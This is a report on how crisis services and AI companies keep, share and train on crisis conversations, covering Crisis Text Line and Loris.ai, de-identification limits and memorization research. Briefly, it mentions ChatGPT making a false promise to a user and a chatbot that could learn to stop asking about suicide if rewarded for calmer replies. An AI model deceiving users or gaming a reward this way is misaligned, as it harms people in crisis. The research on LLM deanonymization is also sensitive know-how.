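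Being right 12% of the time is probably fine if the chatbot only asks a question or shows a helpline number. That accuracy is too low for messaging someone's mother, who may be terrified by an alert about a line from a short story. After a few false alarms, she may also stop taking the alerts seriously.

Human review removes many errors, but a false alarm rate of 0.1% would produce 2.8 million flags a week. If each flag took five minutes and each reviewer read for 30 hours a week, the work would take about 7,800 reviewers. Trusted Contact avoids much of this work because the company only has to review users who have signed up. Extending alerts to every user would require a far more accurate detector or a much larger staff than any company has described.

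The chatbot could also reduce the errors by asking a direct question, such as "Are you thinking about killing yourself?" If this ruled out nine in ten of the false alarms and missed none of the real cases, the detector in the first row of the table would be as good as the one in the second. But some real cases would be missed, because people who expect an honest answer to bring the police or a call to their parents have a reason to say no.

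## Governing the records of crisis conversations

People may also hold back because they don't know who will read the conversation afterward or what it will be used for. Crisis services have made mistakes both in sharing conversations and in failing to keep them. Crisis Text Line let a for-profit company use its conversations. The Veterans Crisis Line kept no texts for more than ten years, so it could not check what its responder had written to a veteran who died.

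### How conversations reached a for-profit company

Crisis Text Line first shared its records with academics. Popular Science's *How Crisis Text Line Is (Carefully) Sharing What Users Say* reports that the service spent a year preparing, working with a university and two federal health agencies to set up an ethics committee. Researchers had to apply for access, the data left out identifying details, and texters could opt out. The service held more than 17 million messages at the time.

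From February 2016 its website also ruled out commercial use, adding "Never ever ever." Reierson (2024), in *Commentary on "Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships"*, used archived web pages and public records to trace what happened to that promise. Timothy Reierson volunteered for the service in 2020 and 2021 and now campaigns for it to change. His main dates are:

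- By July 29, 2017, the promise had disappeared from the website.
- On November 16, 2017, a for-profit company called Loris.ai came into being. Nancy Lublin was chief executive of both Loris and Crisis Text Line.
- On January 10, 2018, Loris received a license to use the service's conversations after de-identification, which means removing or replacing details that could show whose they are.
- In March 2018, Loris offered a first version of its product, which was software for customer service.

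According to Crisis Text Line's *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service*, Loris had not accessed any data since the beginning of 2020, long before most people heard of the sharing. The board later froze the data-sharing agreement but did not end it.

Politico reported on the arrangement on January 28, 2022. Crisis Text Line at first replied that the story had "cherry-picked" information, according to Vice's *Crisis Text Line and the Silicon Valleyfication of Everything*. Three days after the report, Crisis Text Line ended the arrangement and asked Loris to delete the data. The request alone does not show that Loris deleted the conversations, and deletion would not undo whatever Loris had already built from them.

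### The argument for sharing, and the objections

The fullest defense came from danah boyd, a technology researcher who had been on the board from the beginning and chaired it for part of 2020. In *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* (2022), boyd explains that a text service has to store messages because texters may come back hours later and get a different responder, who needs to see what they have already said. Once the messages existed, she thought it would be unethical not to use them to train counselors, because otherwise the next person in crisis would get worse help. She applied similar reasoning to triage and academic research.

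The board wanted income that didn't depend on donors, but it had turned down insurers and others who wanted the data. Technology companies were sending people in crisis to the service, often without contributing to the cost. The service already taught crisis skills, and teaching them in other workplaces seemed like a way to earn money. The board let Lublin start a separate company, Loris, and kept a significant share in it. It gave Loris controlled access to de-identified conversations on terms like those for researchers. boyd voted for the plan because she hoped that fewer people would need a crisis line if more people learned these skills. She later wrote that she would have voted against it had she known what she knew by 2022.

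Her argument is strong for training and supervising counselors, because this benefits future texters, including the many present texters who will come back. It is much weaker for Loris. boyd describes the agreement as solely for building training that would improve mental health more broadly, but Loris's product was for customer service. She also writes that the board firmly opposed selling data, but the service owned part of Loris, so it stood to profit from the company's use of the data much as a seller would.

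The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, objected to any commercial use of crisis conversations, no matter how carefully the service had removed names. In its own defense, the service had quoted EPIC as calling it "a model steward of personal data". EPIC (2022) replied that the phrase came from a 2018 letter to the Federal Communications Commission supporting the service's application for access to phone location data in emergencies. EPIC had based its statements on a discussion of how the service removed identifying details for academic research, not on a technical review, and EPIC and the service had not discussed the arrangement with Loris.

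No one has shown that Loris identified a texter, but EPIC's objection doesn't depend on that. People may share less, or stay away, if they think a company will profit from what they write in a crisis. WIRED's *The Real Harm of Crisis Text Line's Data Sharing* suggests imagining an automatic reply that plainly announces the commercial use, then considering whether you would keep texting. An AI company could apply the same test to each planned use of its crisis conversations, ideally by asking former users.

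### Whether anyone can consent through a link

Crisis Text Line defended its approach to consent mainly by saying that it sends every texter a link to its terms before the conversation starts. In a 2019 paper that offered the academic program as a guide for other organizations, Anthony Pisani and colleagues listed this link as the way the service told users about research. Reierson finds it implausible that people in crisis read the terms. He adds that many texters are minors, for whom research rules are stricter, and that volunteers write much of each conversation but had no terms of their own until October 2022.

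boyd largely agrees about the link. "A ToS is not consent," she writes, meaning terms of service, and she had advised colleagues to assume that nobody would read them. But she also thinks consent has limits, since she supports active rescue when a texter who has not agreed to it is about to die.

Gunther Eysenbach, editor of the journal that published the 2019 paper, responded in *Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai Controversy Highlights the Complexity of Informed Consent* (2025). He accepts that a link doesn't necessarily amount to informed consent. But he argues that research on de-identified data often doesn't need consent, provided an independent ethics board has weighed the risks. The academic program did require its researchers to get such a board's approval. He thinks Crisis Text Line's main mistake was to promise that it would never share data commercially and then assume that people who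 accepted research would also accept commercial sharing.

That is a reasonable position on academic research, but an ethics board can judge only what it knows about. Reierson argues that the boards approved studies on the understanding that there would be no commercial use. He cites Megan Ranney, a member of the service's data ethics committee, as saying that the service had not told the committee's members about Loris. The committee reported to the service's chief data scientist, so it was less independent than Eysenbach's praise suggests.

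Eysenbach and Reierson also disagree about how much Loris affects the 2019 paper. Eysenbach treats Loris as a separate matter that arose after the study period. Loris did arise after the study ended in 2017, but it had held its license for a year when the paper came out, and the paper did not mention it. The journal has since published a correction that describes the authors' ties to both organizations. Two of them, Pisani and Madelyn Gould, were on Crisis Text Line's clinical advisory board and also worked on the main study of whether its texters felt better.

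After a conversation, a service could ask separately for consent to use the record in research, and say in the same sentence that refusing won't affect future help. About a fifth of Crisis Text Line's texters answer its survey. If a fifth also answered this question and half of them agreed, 1.5 million contacts a year would yield about 150,000 usable records. These would overrepresent satisfied texters, and a child's agreement would not be enough on its own. But researchers would still have a lot of material, and the texters would know what they had agreed to.

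Consent is a poor basis for uses of texters' information that the service can't do without, such as supervision, because someone who needs help tonight can't freely refuse them. Until November 2023, Shout relied only on consent. It now relies mainly on other grounds in UK law, including the public interest in confidential support, and asks for consent only for extras such as its survey. This seems more honest, though it means the charity decides what is justified and a texter who disagrees has to object.

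### What Crisis Text Line's policy allows now

The table covers the parts of Crisis Text Line's April 2026 privacy policy that matter most for records.

| Subject | What the policy provides | What a texter might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Starting a conversation counts as accepting the policy | Changes take effect as soon as the service posts them |
| Identifying data | The service keeps it for up to seven years, then deletes or anonymizes it | Anonymized conversations can outlast the limit |
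| De-identified data | The service keeps it indefinitely and may share it "for any reason" | There is no exception for commercial use |
| Deletion | A texter sends the word DELETE and confirms | The service can refuse, for instance if deletion takes unreasonable technical effort |
| Legal demands | The service may disclose identifying data in response to a court order, subpoena or "government request" | The policy lists government requests separately from court orders |
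| Children | As a nonprofit, the service is exempt from the federal law on the online privacy of children under 13 | Parents may assume that the law applies |

Users can text the word DELETE to have their transcripts erased as well as their names and numbers, which is a stronger right than many apps offer. But the service can't recall de-identified data that it has already shared, so a request made a year later may remove much less than one made the same night.

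Some things improved after 2022. The sharing with Loris ended, the terms gained a short summary in plain language, and volunteers got their own terms. The privacy policy now opens with a summary too, which says the service may share anonymized data "for any other reasons". The service describes a formal process, with contracts, for academic research.

Texters still agree by starting a conversation, though, and the policy does not restore the ban on commercial use. The policy would therefore allow another arrangement like Loris, which doesn't mean that Crisis Text Line has or wants one. The service could promise a ban elsewhere on its website, but the 2016 promise was on a web page too. A ban would be stronger in the policy itself, along with a rule that any later change applies only to new conversations.

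### What de-identification leaves in

Much of this depends on whether de-identified conversations really are anonymous. Crisis Text Line's policy defines identifying information as data that can uniquely identify someone, such as a full name or home address, and treats a record as non-identifiable once the service has removed or replaced that information. Ordinary details can also identify a person when combined.

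Suppose a texter mentions that she is 16, has a twin, and has just moved from another state, and her record still shows an area code covering a million people. About 12,500 of them are 16, and about 6,250 of those are girls. If 3% of these girls are twins, that leaves about 190, and if 1% of those have just moved, about two. A classmate could probably tell which of the two she was, and could then read everything else she wrote.

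boyd acknowledges this risk. Researchers got limited data under contracts that forbade them to identify anyone, precisely because removing names might not be enough. Those contracts protected texters as much as the removal did. A clause that allows sharing "for any reason" doesn't by itself guarantee that the next recipient will sign one.

Shout's public explanation of its research sharing could also mislead. About three weeks after Crisis Text Line ended its relationship with Loris, Shout (2022) told its texters that it removes names, addresses, cities, workplaces and contact details before sharing data with selected academics, and that "researchers cannot access complete conversations". That list doesn't include any of the details in the example above, except perhaps the area code.

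Many readers would take that sentence to mean that researchers see only extracts or statistics. But Mental Health Innovations' *Academic partnerships* describes work with Imperial College London that uses software to recognize stages such as rapport-building and problem-solving in hundreds of thousands of conversations. The software would almost certainly need most of the messages, in order, to do this. "Complete" most likely meant a conversation with the identifying details still in it. That would make the sentence true, but a texter could reasonably feel misled. "Researchers can read what you wrote, with your name and contact details removed" would have been clearer.

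Shout's current notice is more open about internal uses. It explains, for example, that anonymized conversations were used to train an AI to play a texter so that responders can practice. Under Mental Health Innovations' *Marketing and Fundraising Data Privacy Policy*, updated in July 2026, the charity also does not use information from support conversations for marketing or fundraising, a restriction that Crisis Text Line's policy lacks.

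This problem is harder for general-purpose chatbots. Software could remove every name from a record as long as Sophie Rottenberg's and still leave a life story that anyone close to her would recognize.

### Ten years without texts

The Veterans Crisis Line began answering texts in November 2011, but responders did not start copying them into the line's records until May 2022, according to VA OIG, the inspector general's office that investigated the veteran's death in 2021. A planning document from 2016 specified that the line would store nothing from texts except statistics for billing and accounting. Staff started work on a system for keeping texts in 2019, but the line abandoned one planned system in 2021.

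The line kept the responder's notes, some of which were wrong. In one entry, the responder recorded that the patient had said yes when asked about using the line again in a crisis. A reviewer who later read the texts found that the responder had never asked. Without the texts, nobody could have corrected the entry.

Before the inspectors obtained the conversation, the line's director of quality and training wrote to the responder that the veteran "couldn't have received better". The line's leaders had also decided that they had too little information to investigate the causes fully. The inspectors then passed on the relative's screenshots, and within about a week two of the line's own reviewers rated the risk assessment unsuccessful.

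Without saved texts, monitors could judge any text conversation only while it was happening, not after a complaint or a death. The line's review of seven of the responder's other contacts covered one call and six chats, presumably because there were no texts to read. VA OIG lists its recommendation on keeping texts as implemented in March 2024.

Deleting all the messages had protected veterans from leaks and misuse, but it also kept the crisis line from finding out what it was doing badly. The family learned what had happened only because the messages were still on a phone. A company that quickly deletes crisis chats to protect privacy should ask how it would investigate a death.

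### Trackers on crisis websites

Information can also leak before a conversation starts. For *Suicide Hotlines Promise Anonymity* (2023), The Markup tested the websites of 186 local centers in the 988 network for the Meta Pixel, code that sends Facebook's parent company data on what visitors do so that organizations can target advertisements. The Markup contacted 33 of the centers (18%) about the code on their sites.

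All of those sites reported when someone opened the homepage, and many also reported when a visitor tapped a button to call for help. One center's site sent the button's text, "call or text 988", with a code that Facebook uses to match visitors to accounts. When someone filled in its contact form, the site also sent their name and email address, both hashed, or scrambled by a fixed formula.

Hashing gives little protection here. The same address always produces the same scrambled text, so a company that already knows someone's address can scramble it and look for a match. The network's administrator pointed out that the data was encrypted. Encryption in transit protects it from eavesdroppers but not from the company that receives it.

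There was no evidence that Facebook or the centers had tried to identify anyone, and the test covered websites, not the content of calls or texts. Most explanations for the code were ordinary. One center traced it to a plug-in, and others had used it to advertise for staff or volunteers. The director of the Idaho hotline had never heard of the Meta Pixel. Four centers had completely removed the code by the time of follow-up tests, and others removed it later or promised to.

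Crisis Text Line's policy openly allows pixels and similar tools on its website. These tools may collect information about whether a visitor has contacted the service before, and the service may use that information to look for volunteers and donors. This is hard to reconcile with the care the service takes with conversations, since even the fact that someone has texted a crisis line is sensitive.

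An AI company could easily make the same mistake. Its app may record every tap, including taps on "call 988", to help designers improve the product. The company should keep data about crisis banners, helpline links and trusted-contact settings out of its advertising and analytics tools. It should then test the live app the way The Markup tested the websites, by checking what data leaves the device.

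### Which rules reach a chat with an AI

HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, covers much less than people tend to assume. It applies to most health care providers, to insurers, and to companies that handle records for them. A hospital that gives its patients a chatbot generally has to protect those conversations under HIPAA, but the law usually doesn't cover the same words typed into a general-purpose chatbot at home.

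Consumer law fills part of the gap. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that deceives people about how it uses their data, so an AI company that broke a promise like "Never ever ever" would risk legal action. The FTC has much less power over nonprofits. A company running a commercial chatbot also can't claim the exemption from children's privacy law that Crisis Text Line describes, so in some ways the law is stricter with AI companies than with crisis charities.

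Rules against deception do little to restrain a company that makes few promises. Wording as broad as "for any reason" gives users almost nothing to enforce. Regulators may come to demand more, but the FTC inquiry described in Public Citizen's *FTC's AI Chatbots Investigation Must Be Catalyst for Stronger, Enforceable Guardrails* only gathers information. It covers how seven chatbot companies, including Alphabet, Meta and OpenAI, handle personal data.

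UK law sets its rules by the type of information rather than the type of organization that holds it. According to Shout's notice, a service needs an additional legal reason to use details about someone's health or sexuality, and people can ask for a copy of their information, object to a use of it or request its deletion. A company that already meets these standards for its British users could extend them to all its users.

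Courts can override a company's own deletion schedule. In May 2025, in The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, a US judge ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had deleted themselves. The duty to keep new conversations ended that September. Although the case had nothing to do with mental health, the order covered conversations about personal crises as well as everyday ones. A company should therefore never guarantee deletion, and should tell users when a court has suspended it.

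A service can also collect less information, so that it has less to hand over. The *Helpline privacy policy* of CALM, a UK suicide prevention charity, explains that helpline staff neither see nor record callers' phone numbers and that the helpline has no access to webchat users' IP addresses. This protects people's privacy well, but in an emergency staff would probably have to persuade the person to say where they are.

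### Four decisions for an operator

If a chatbot's operator doesn't choose a policy on crisis records, the software's default settings will determine what is kept. It is better for the operator to decide before launch who can open a record, how long it is kept, what deletion removes, and who outside the organization may use it.

Shout's limits on access are a good model. Its responders can't see a texter's phone number, but a clinician can pass on details in an emergency. An AI company could likewise show reviewers a flagged conversation without the account holder's name, and reveal the name only if they decide to contact someone. It should log each time an employee opens a crisis conversation, and have someone outside the team check the log.

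The veteran's case suggests a minimum retention period. The inspectors notified the line of their inspection nine or ten months after the death, so a service that deleted transcripts after 30 or 90 days would have had nothing to show them. A year or two seems reasonable for conversations that reached a reviewer or raised a serious concern, with an extension when someone dies or complains. Keeping every conversation for seven years is harder to justify, particularly when the texter is a child. Shout counts the seven years from a person's last contact, so someone who texts at 15 and again at 21 could have both conversations on file until they are 28.

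A company that holds crisis transcripts has a conflict of interest, because a transcript that explains a death may also be evidence against the company. The rule on when to preserve transcripts should therefore be public and should not depend on what they show. It should also cover whether and how the family can see them.

Users need to know which copies of a chat are deleted, because deleting the visible one may leave its contents in a safety summary, a reviewer's notes, a backup or a research dataset. Crisis Text Line and Shout both advise people to consider deleting messages from their own phones, which keeps them from a partner or parent who picks up the phone but doesn't remove the service's copy. Chatbot apps usually list past conversations in the account, so someone living with an abuser may need to hide one immediately but keep it as evidence. Apps should therefore have separate buttons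 for "Remove from this device" and "Delete everywhere".

Sharing crisis conversations outside the service needs the strictest rule, because an operator can't reliably get the data back. The terms should name the permitted recipients and purposes and prohibit all others. Crisis Text Line had an ethics committee, but its members reviewed academic proposals, while the board separately approved the arrangement with Loris. A committee meant to protect users should review every proposal to share crisis conversations, including those from the company's subsidiaries and product teams, and have the power to reject any of them.

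## Deciding whether to train AI on crisis conversations

Training an AI model is one of the hardest uses of crisis records to undo, because what the model learned from a transcript is hard to remove even after a company deletes the transcript. The benefits and risks of training depend on what the model is for.

| Use | What the model produces | Who sees it | Main worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage classifier | A score for urgency | The service's staff | Missed cases |
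| Practice partner for trainees | An invented texter's messages | Trainees | Repeating a real person's story |
| Chatbot | Replies to people in crisis | Possibly millions of users | Leaked details and copied mistakes |
| Test for a chatbot | Replies to grade | The developer | Giving transcripts to an outside company |
| Unrelated commercial product | Customer service advice, for example | Paying customers | Profit from distress, with nothing for texters |

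The case for training on crisis conversations is strongest for the triage classifier, because it needs to recognize how people really write and can't recite a message when it outputs only a number. Testing a model on these conversations is also less risky than training on them, because the model learns nothing from a test unless the test conversations later end up in training data. Rein and colleagues keep half of DistressBench private to detect such leaks.

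The case for using crisis conversations to fine-tune a public chatbot is much weaker. Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on a smaller, specialized set of examples. There is almost no case for using the conversations to build an unrelated product, such as the one Loris built. Even research can move toward unrelated uses. Reierson found that a paper from Crisis Text Line's academic program mentioned "customer service" as a possible extension of its work.

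### What real conversations add

People in crisis often write indirectly. Eysenbach quotes a 2015 talk in which Nancy Lublin, then head of Crisis Text Line, said that "numbs" and "sleeve" in a text meant a 99% match for cutting. That figure doesn't measure how many cases the pair missed, but few people inventing test messages would have thought to put those words together.

Invented data can also leave out whole groups of people. In *EMPATH*, Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label emotions in 2,478 Crisis Text Line conversations about grief with texters who identified as Black. The model labeled one message "hopeful" when the texter had written, in African American Language, about feeling alone, with only a son who understood. The researchers think such errors were too rare to change their overall results, because another classifier judged that only about 6% of the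 texts were most likely in that variety of English. In triage, though, an error that mainly affects one group would make that group wait longer.

Responders' replies can also be more specific than synthetic ones. In one real conversation, a volunteer told a bereaved parent about an online community for people in the same situation. In a comparable synthetic conversation, the AI playing the volunteer suggested 988 and the emergency room.

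These are good reasons to use some real conversations, but not necessarily millions. *Hanging in the Balance* (2025), a study of turning points in crisis counseling, drew on more than 1.5 million redacted Crisis Text Line conversations but fine-tuned its language model on only 10,000.

### What a model could learn wrongly

A transcript records what the responder wrote but doesn't reliably show whether it helped. Of the conversations that monitors at the Veterans Crisis Line rated on suicidal plan and intent, about a fifth failed. A chatbot trained to imitate every reply would learn those mistakes along with the good work. Selecting only the successful conversations is difficult because most texters don't answer the survey. *Hanging in the Balance* counts a conversation as unsuccessful if the texter leaves without closure. That is workable for research, but texters stop replying for many reasons.

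Rewarding a model for immediate relief could be worse. Gong and colleagues found that texters' distress rose slightly on average after a volunteer asked a question, and fell after reassurance, suggestions or information. They attribute this to questions inviting people to say more. A chatbot rewarded whenever the person's next message sounds calmer might therefore learn to stop asking about suicide.

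Also, some good replies are true only when a person writes them. A responder can honestly say that a supervisor is calling for help, but a chatbot that copied the sentence would be making the kind of false promise that ChatGPT made to Brooks.

### How models memorize text

Training adjusts a language model so that it gives higher probability to the words that actually come next in its training text. The model learns general patterns from common phrases, but a rare detail, such as an unusual name, follows no pattern, so the model may memorize it. *TRAP* (2026) explains that most tests for memorization check whether the trained model gives a sensitive word a higher probability than some reference would. Testers can also give the model the text that came before the detail and see whether it produces the detail.

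Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned a small model on German hospital records to write follow-up plans, a task that doesn't require patients' names. When given the preceding text and a name's first letter, the model completed names correctly 91 times, compared with 25 before fine-tuning. Those 25 were presumably guesses, and the correct completions included only 15 different names in either case, so the leak was real but small.

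The effect of repetition is less clear. Szep and colleagues found that the number of times a name appeared explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often they could extract it. In *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026) planted invented medicine names in fictional patient records, copied some of the records up to 64 times, and found that more copies generally led to more leakage. Their experiment is probably closer to what happens when someone repeatedly texts a crisis line with the same story. If so, the heaviest users, who already had some of the worst results at Crisis Text Line, would also be the most exposed to leaks.

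A chatbot that never recites its training text in ordinary use may still have memorized some of it. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) reports that some leading commercial models have memorized enormous amounts of copyrighted text, and that further training can cause models to reproduce text they have memorized. A model's refusal to provide transcripts therefore isn't enough to show that it is safe.

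### What remains after the names are gone

Suppose a service has 12 million conversations, and one in five contains a single identifier, such as a full name or phone number. Software that removes 99% of those 2.4 million identifiers leaves 24,000, each of which could expose someone.

Even 99% is optimistic. Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026), in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards*, tested several tools on 100 notes from a children's cancer service. The table applies the shares they measured to the example.

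| Tool | Identifiers caught | Left among 2.4 million |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical | 99% | 24,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best-balanced language model | 96.0% | 96,000 |
| OpenMed PII, built for the task | 80.1% | about 478,000 |
| Stanford TiDE, built for the task | 75.9% | about 578,000 |

The last column is only a rough guide, because hospital notes differ from text messages and 72% of the identifiers in the notes were dates. The Stanford tool also normally uses a list of each patient's details, which the researchers withheld to make the comparison fair. But crisis services often don't have such a list either.

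The tools and the human annotators both missed many local identifiers, such as a hospital's initials or the name of a building. The language models removed 414 items that the annotators hadn't marked. An expert reviewed 49 of these, and all were real identifiers. Naming the missed categories in the instructions recovered 48 of the 61 local identifiers that Sonnet had missed. A crisis service could likewise instruct a model to remove the names of schools, clinics and youth clubs.

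Using fewer conversations would help even more. At the same rates, 10,000 conversations would contain 2,000 identifiers, and software that removed 99% of them would leave 20. People could read all 10,000 conversations in about 830 hours, at five minutes each, and catch most of the remaining identifiers. Reading 12 million at that pace would take a million hours, which is impractical.

A rare story can also identify someone even without a name. In *Anonpsy* (2026), psychiatrists compared patients' stories with rewritten versions, and in one case the versions from two rewriting methods both still reminded them of the original patient. AI can now do part of the work of identifying people. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used widely available models with web search to link 6 of 24 anonymized interviews with scientists to specific published work. *Large-scale online deanonymization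 with LLMs* (2026) describes an AI agent that proposed matches for 11 of 33 scientists from the same collection, though two of the matches contradicted the transcripts.

In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) built a larger test from 822 synthetic interviews based on real people with public web pages. They took a sample of interviews whose subjects AI models could already identify and masked the names of people, places and organizations. At least one model still identified the person behind 85.3% of these interviews. Replacing identifying details with plausible false ones halved the models' average accuracy.

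That 85.3% would be far too high for texters, most of whom have no public page that matches their story. Wen and Li searched all 1,250 real interviews in the collection Li had used and verified matches for 43, or 3.4%. But a parent or classmate could recognize a texter without a web page.

Even a conversation that can't be traced to anyone reveals a lot about the person in it. Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, had one AI play users with known profiles and another guess the profile details from the conversations. Although the simulated users had instructions to keep personal information private, 239 of the 240 conversations exposed at least one sensitive fact about mental health, and 45% exposed all six that the researchers considered most sensitive.

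### Adding noise or rewriting the record

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect a model. During training, it caps each example's influence and adds random noise. The guarantee is

P(result with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it) + δ

where "result" is anything someone might observe about the finished model and δ is a tiny extra probability. A smaller ε means stronger protection. With ε = 1, including one record can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely, ignoring δ. With ε = 8, the value in Zhao and colleagues' main comparison, the limit is nearly 3,000 times.

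The guarantee also usually covers each record rather than each person. If someone has had ten conversations with the service, protection at ε = 1 for each conversation weakens to roughly ε = 10 for that person, and the limit rises to about 22,000. A crisis service should therefore count all of a person's conversations as one record.

The noise makes models less useful. In *SynBench* (2025), classifiers trained on the original text of one medical dataset scored about 68 to 74, while those trained on synthetic text generated with differential privacy scored about 3 to 31. Always guessing the most common answer scored 9. Much of the loss came from using synthetic text at all, since classifiers trained on synthetic text without the privacy protection scored only 10 to 53.

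Zhao and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, compared several methods on the same records. Training on the originals gave the best performance and the most leakage. Removing standard identifiers barely helped, because the filter didn't flag the invented medicines as private. Differential privacy cut leakage but made the model noticeably worse. The best balance came from instructing another model to rewrite each record and replace rare details with plausible fictional ones.

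However, rewriting offers no mathematical guarantee of privacy, and it can distort the content. *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025) warns that incorrect de-identification can change clinically relevant facts. In a crisis conversation, a rare detail may be the reason the person texted. If the software changes a violent stepfather into a strict teacher, the responder's questions about safety at home no longer make sense, and a model trained on the conversation learns to ask them in the wrong situation.

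### Bringing researchers to the data

A service can also keep the conversations and let approved researchers work on them under its control. A Lebanese helpline described in *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) transcribed its recordings on site and gave the analysts only redacted text. Kids Help Phone keeps its data in controlled-access storage, according to *Keyphrase Generative Representation of Youth Crisis Conversations Beyond Static Taxonomies* (2026). For *EMPATH*, the researchers signed a data use agreement and sent none of Crisis Text Line's data to an outside AI service.

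This is probably the best arrangement for triage research, but it has drawbacks. The EMPATH team had to use a model that could run offline and chose a small one, whose size may have contributed to its errors. Outsiders also can't easily check results based on data they can't see. And the organization can stop supporting secure access. Reierson cites emails showing that Crisis Text Line ended its first such program in September 2017.

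A trained model can also retain private text from its training data, so copying the model out of a secure system should require the same approval as copying the data.

### Invented and clinician-written conversations

Synthetic conversations avoid most of these problems if no real transcripts are used to make them, but their exchanges tend to be unrealistic. *CounselTraj* (2026) found that existing synthetic counseling data has too few short replies, too much detailed description, and clients who are too cooperative. Training on such data prepares a model poorly for a 15-year-old who answers "idk".

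*Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared real peer-support chats with eight sets of synthetic conversations. The synthetic ones could end as hopefully as the real ones, but the person seeking help responded less to what the counselor had just said. One measure was how much the emotion in a counselor's message helps predict the person's next emotional state, once their current state is known. It was 0.019 bits in the real chats and 0.001 in conversations that GPT-4o wrote. Instructions to make the conversations more responsive raised it only to 0.002, and three newer models didn't close the gap either.

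The real chats in this study came from peer supporters, not a crisis line, so the gap may be a different size in crisis conversations. The gap matters most for practice partners, because unresponsive simulated patients probably made the novice counselors who practiced without feedback less empathetic.

For many tests, conversations written by clinicians are a better substitute for real ones. Clinicians can write about situations they know without copying any one person, and include dangerous cases that a random sample would miss. Their conversations may still miss new slang and make people express themselves too clearly. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) suggests combining synthetic scenarios with small samples of de-identified real transcripts. A crisis service could run the tests that use real transcripts on its own computers and give the developer only the scores.

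### What AI companies say about users' chats

AI companies already receive crisis conversations directly. If 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent, ChatGPT receives at least 12 million conversations with these signs in ten weeks. So the responders' messages are the main thing OpenAI could gain from a crisis service's records.

The table gives the three companies' published terms for personal accounts as of late 2025. Companies often revise these terms, so anyone relying on them should check the current wording.

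| Company | Default | How to opt out | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Users choose, but the switch starts in the "on" position | Turn off the model-improvement setting | Anthropic may still use chats flagged for safety review, or sent as feedback |
| Google | On for adults using Gemini | Turn off saved activity | Google keeps chats that human reviewers have seen for up to three years, even if the user deletes them |
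| OpenAI | On | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone" or use a temporary chat | OpenAI may still use a conversation that the user rates |

None of these policies contained a promise to leave conversations about suicide out of training. Anthropic and OpenAI did not train on business customers' data by default, which matters to anyone building a crisis tool on their models.

Anthropic's exception for flagged chats lets it use them to improve its detection of harmful content, enforce its rules and do safety research. There is a reasonable case for using them to improve detection, for the same reasons as for triage. But a chat about self-harm is more likely than most to be flagged, so the opt-out may give the least protection to some of the most sensitive conversations.

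Settings like these have the same problem as a link to the terms before a crisis conversation. A company could exclude crisis conversations from general training by default, then ask some time later whether the user would allow a particular use.

### A procedure for deciding

An organization could work through these steps in order and stop at the first one that the proposal fails.

1. **Purpose.** Name the model, what it will produce and who will see it. "Improving our services" is too vague, because it could cover anything from triage to a public chatbot. Any new use should start again from this step.
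2. **Need.** Show what the current system gets wrong and why real conversations would fix it. Then find the smallest number that would do, for example by training on 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 and stopping when the results level off.
3. **Less sensitive alternative.** Try clinician-written or synthetic conversations first, and compare the results on a small real sample that stays with the service. If the alternative does nearly as well, use it.
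4. **Consent.** Ask after the conversation, separately from the terms of service. The 150,000 or so records a year that this might yield at Crisis Text Line would be fifteen times as many as *Hanging in the Balance* used for fine-tuning. They wouldn't represent all texters, though, so a triage model might also need other records, with a stronger justification and tighter controls. Volunteers should have a say too.
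5. **Outside review.** Give the decision to people with no stake in the product, including former texters and someone who can test for memorization. Eysenbach cites further criteria that they could apply, such as whether the work is socially valuable, whether people can withdraw their data, and whether those affected helped to design it.
6. **Deletion from trained models.** Record which conversations went into which model. The surest way to honor a deletion request is to retrain without that person's data, which is practical for a small classifier that the service rebuilds every few months. It is much harder for a large chatbot. Szep and colleagues found that methods for suppressing private details after training could reduce leakage, but a lower chance of leaking a name is not deletion. If the organization can't remove someone's data from the model, it should say so before asking for consent.
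7. **Who benefits.** Texters take the risk, so future texters should get most of the benefit. A company that wants responders' replies could pay for staff at the crisis service, give it the finished tool for free and publish the results. None of this would make up for failing an earlier step. A service short of money may find that hard to accept, so whoever negotiates the payment should not also approve the use of the data.

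## Choosing what AI may do, and checking it in use

An organization that never trains a model on crisis conversations still has to decide what its AI may do in them. The possible tasks differ mainly in who could catch a mistake and whether they could catch it in time.

| Job | What happens if the AI is wrong | Who can notice |
|---|---|---|
| Helping staff behind the scenes, such as by ordering the queue or checking transcripts | Someone in danger waits, or a bad conversation passes review | Staff, if they also check cases the AI passed over |
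| Suggesting wording to a responder | The responder sends something false, unsafe or generic | The responder, before sending it |
| Referring people to a crisis service | The person gets an unsuitable number, or none | The person, and sometimes the crisis service |
| Holding the conversation | The reply does harm or misses the danger | Often only the user, until a human reviewer reads it |

Referral looks like the safest job that involves contact with the user, but the company usually can't tell whether the user reached anyone. Holding the conversation is riskier because the only person who sees the AI's replies is in crisis and may judge them poorly.

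### When AI suggests the words

When an AI only suggests wording, a person still decides what to send the texter. In 2023, Ashish Sharma and colleagues tested such suggestions with 300 users of TalkLife, an app where people support one another through mental health problems. Some wrote replies alone, while others saw suggested phrases that they could accept, edit or ignore. Replies written with the AI's help scored about 20% higher for empathy. Among people who said they found it hard to support others, the gain was about 39%.

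Nobody in distress received these replies, because the researchers ran the test outside the app. They also left out posts about suicide and self-harm. So the experiment shows that AI can help people write more empathetic messages, but not that the messages help anyone in a crisis.

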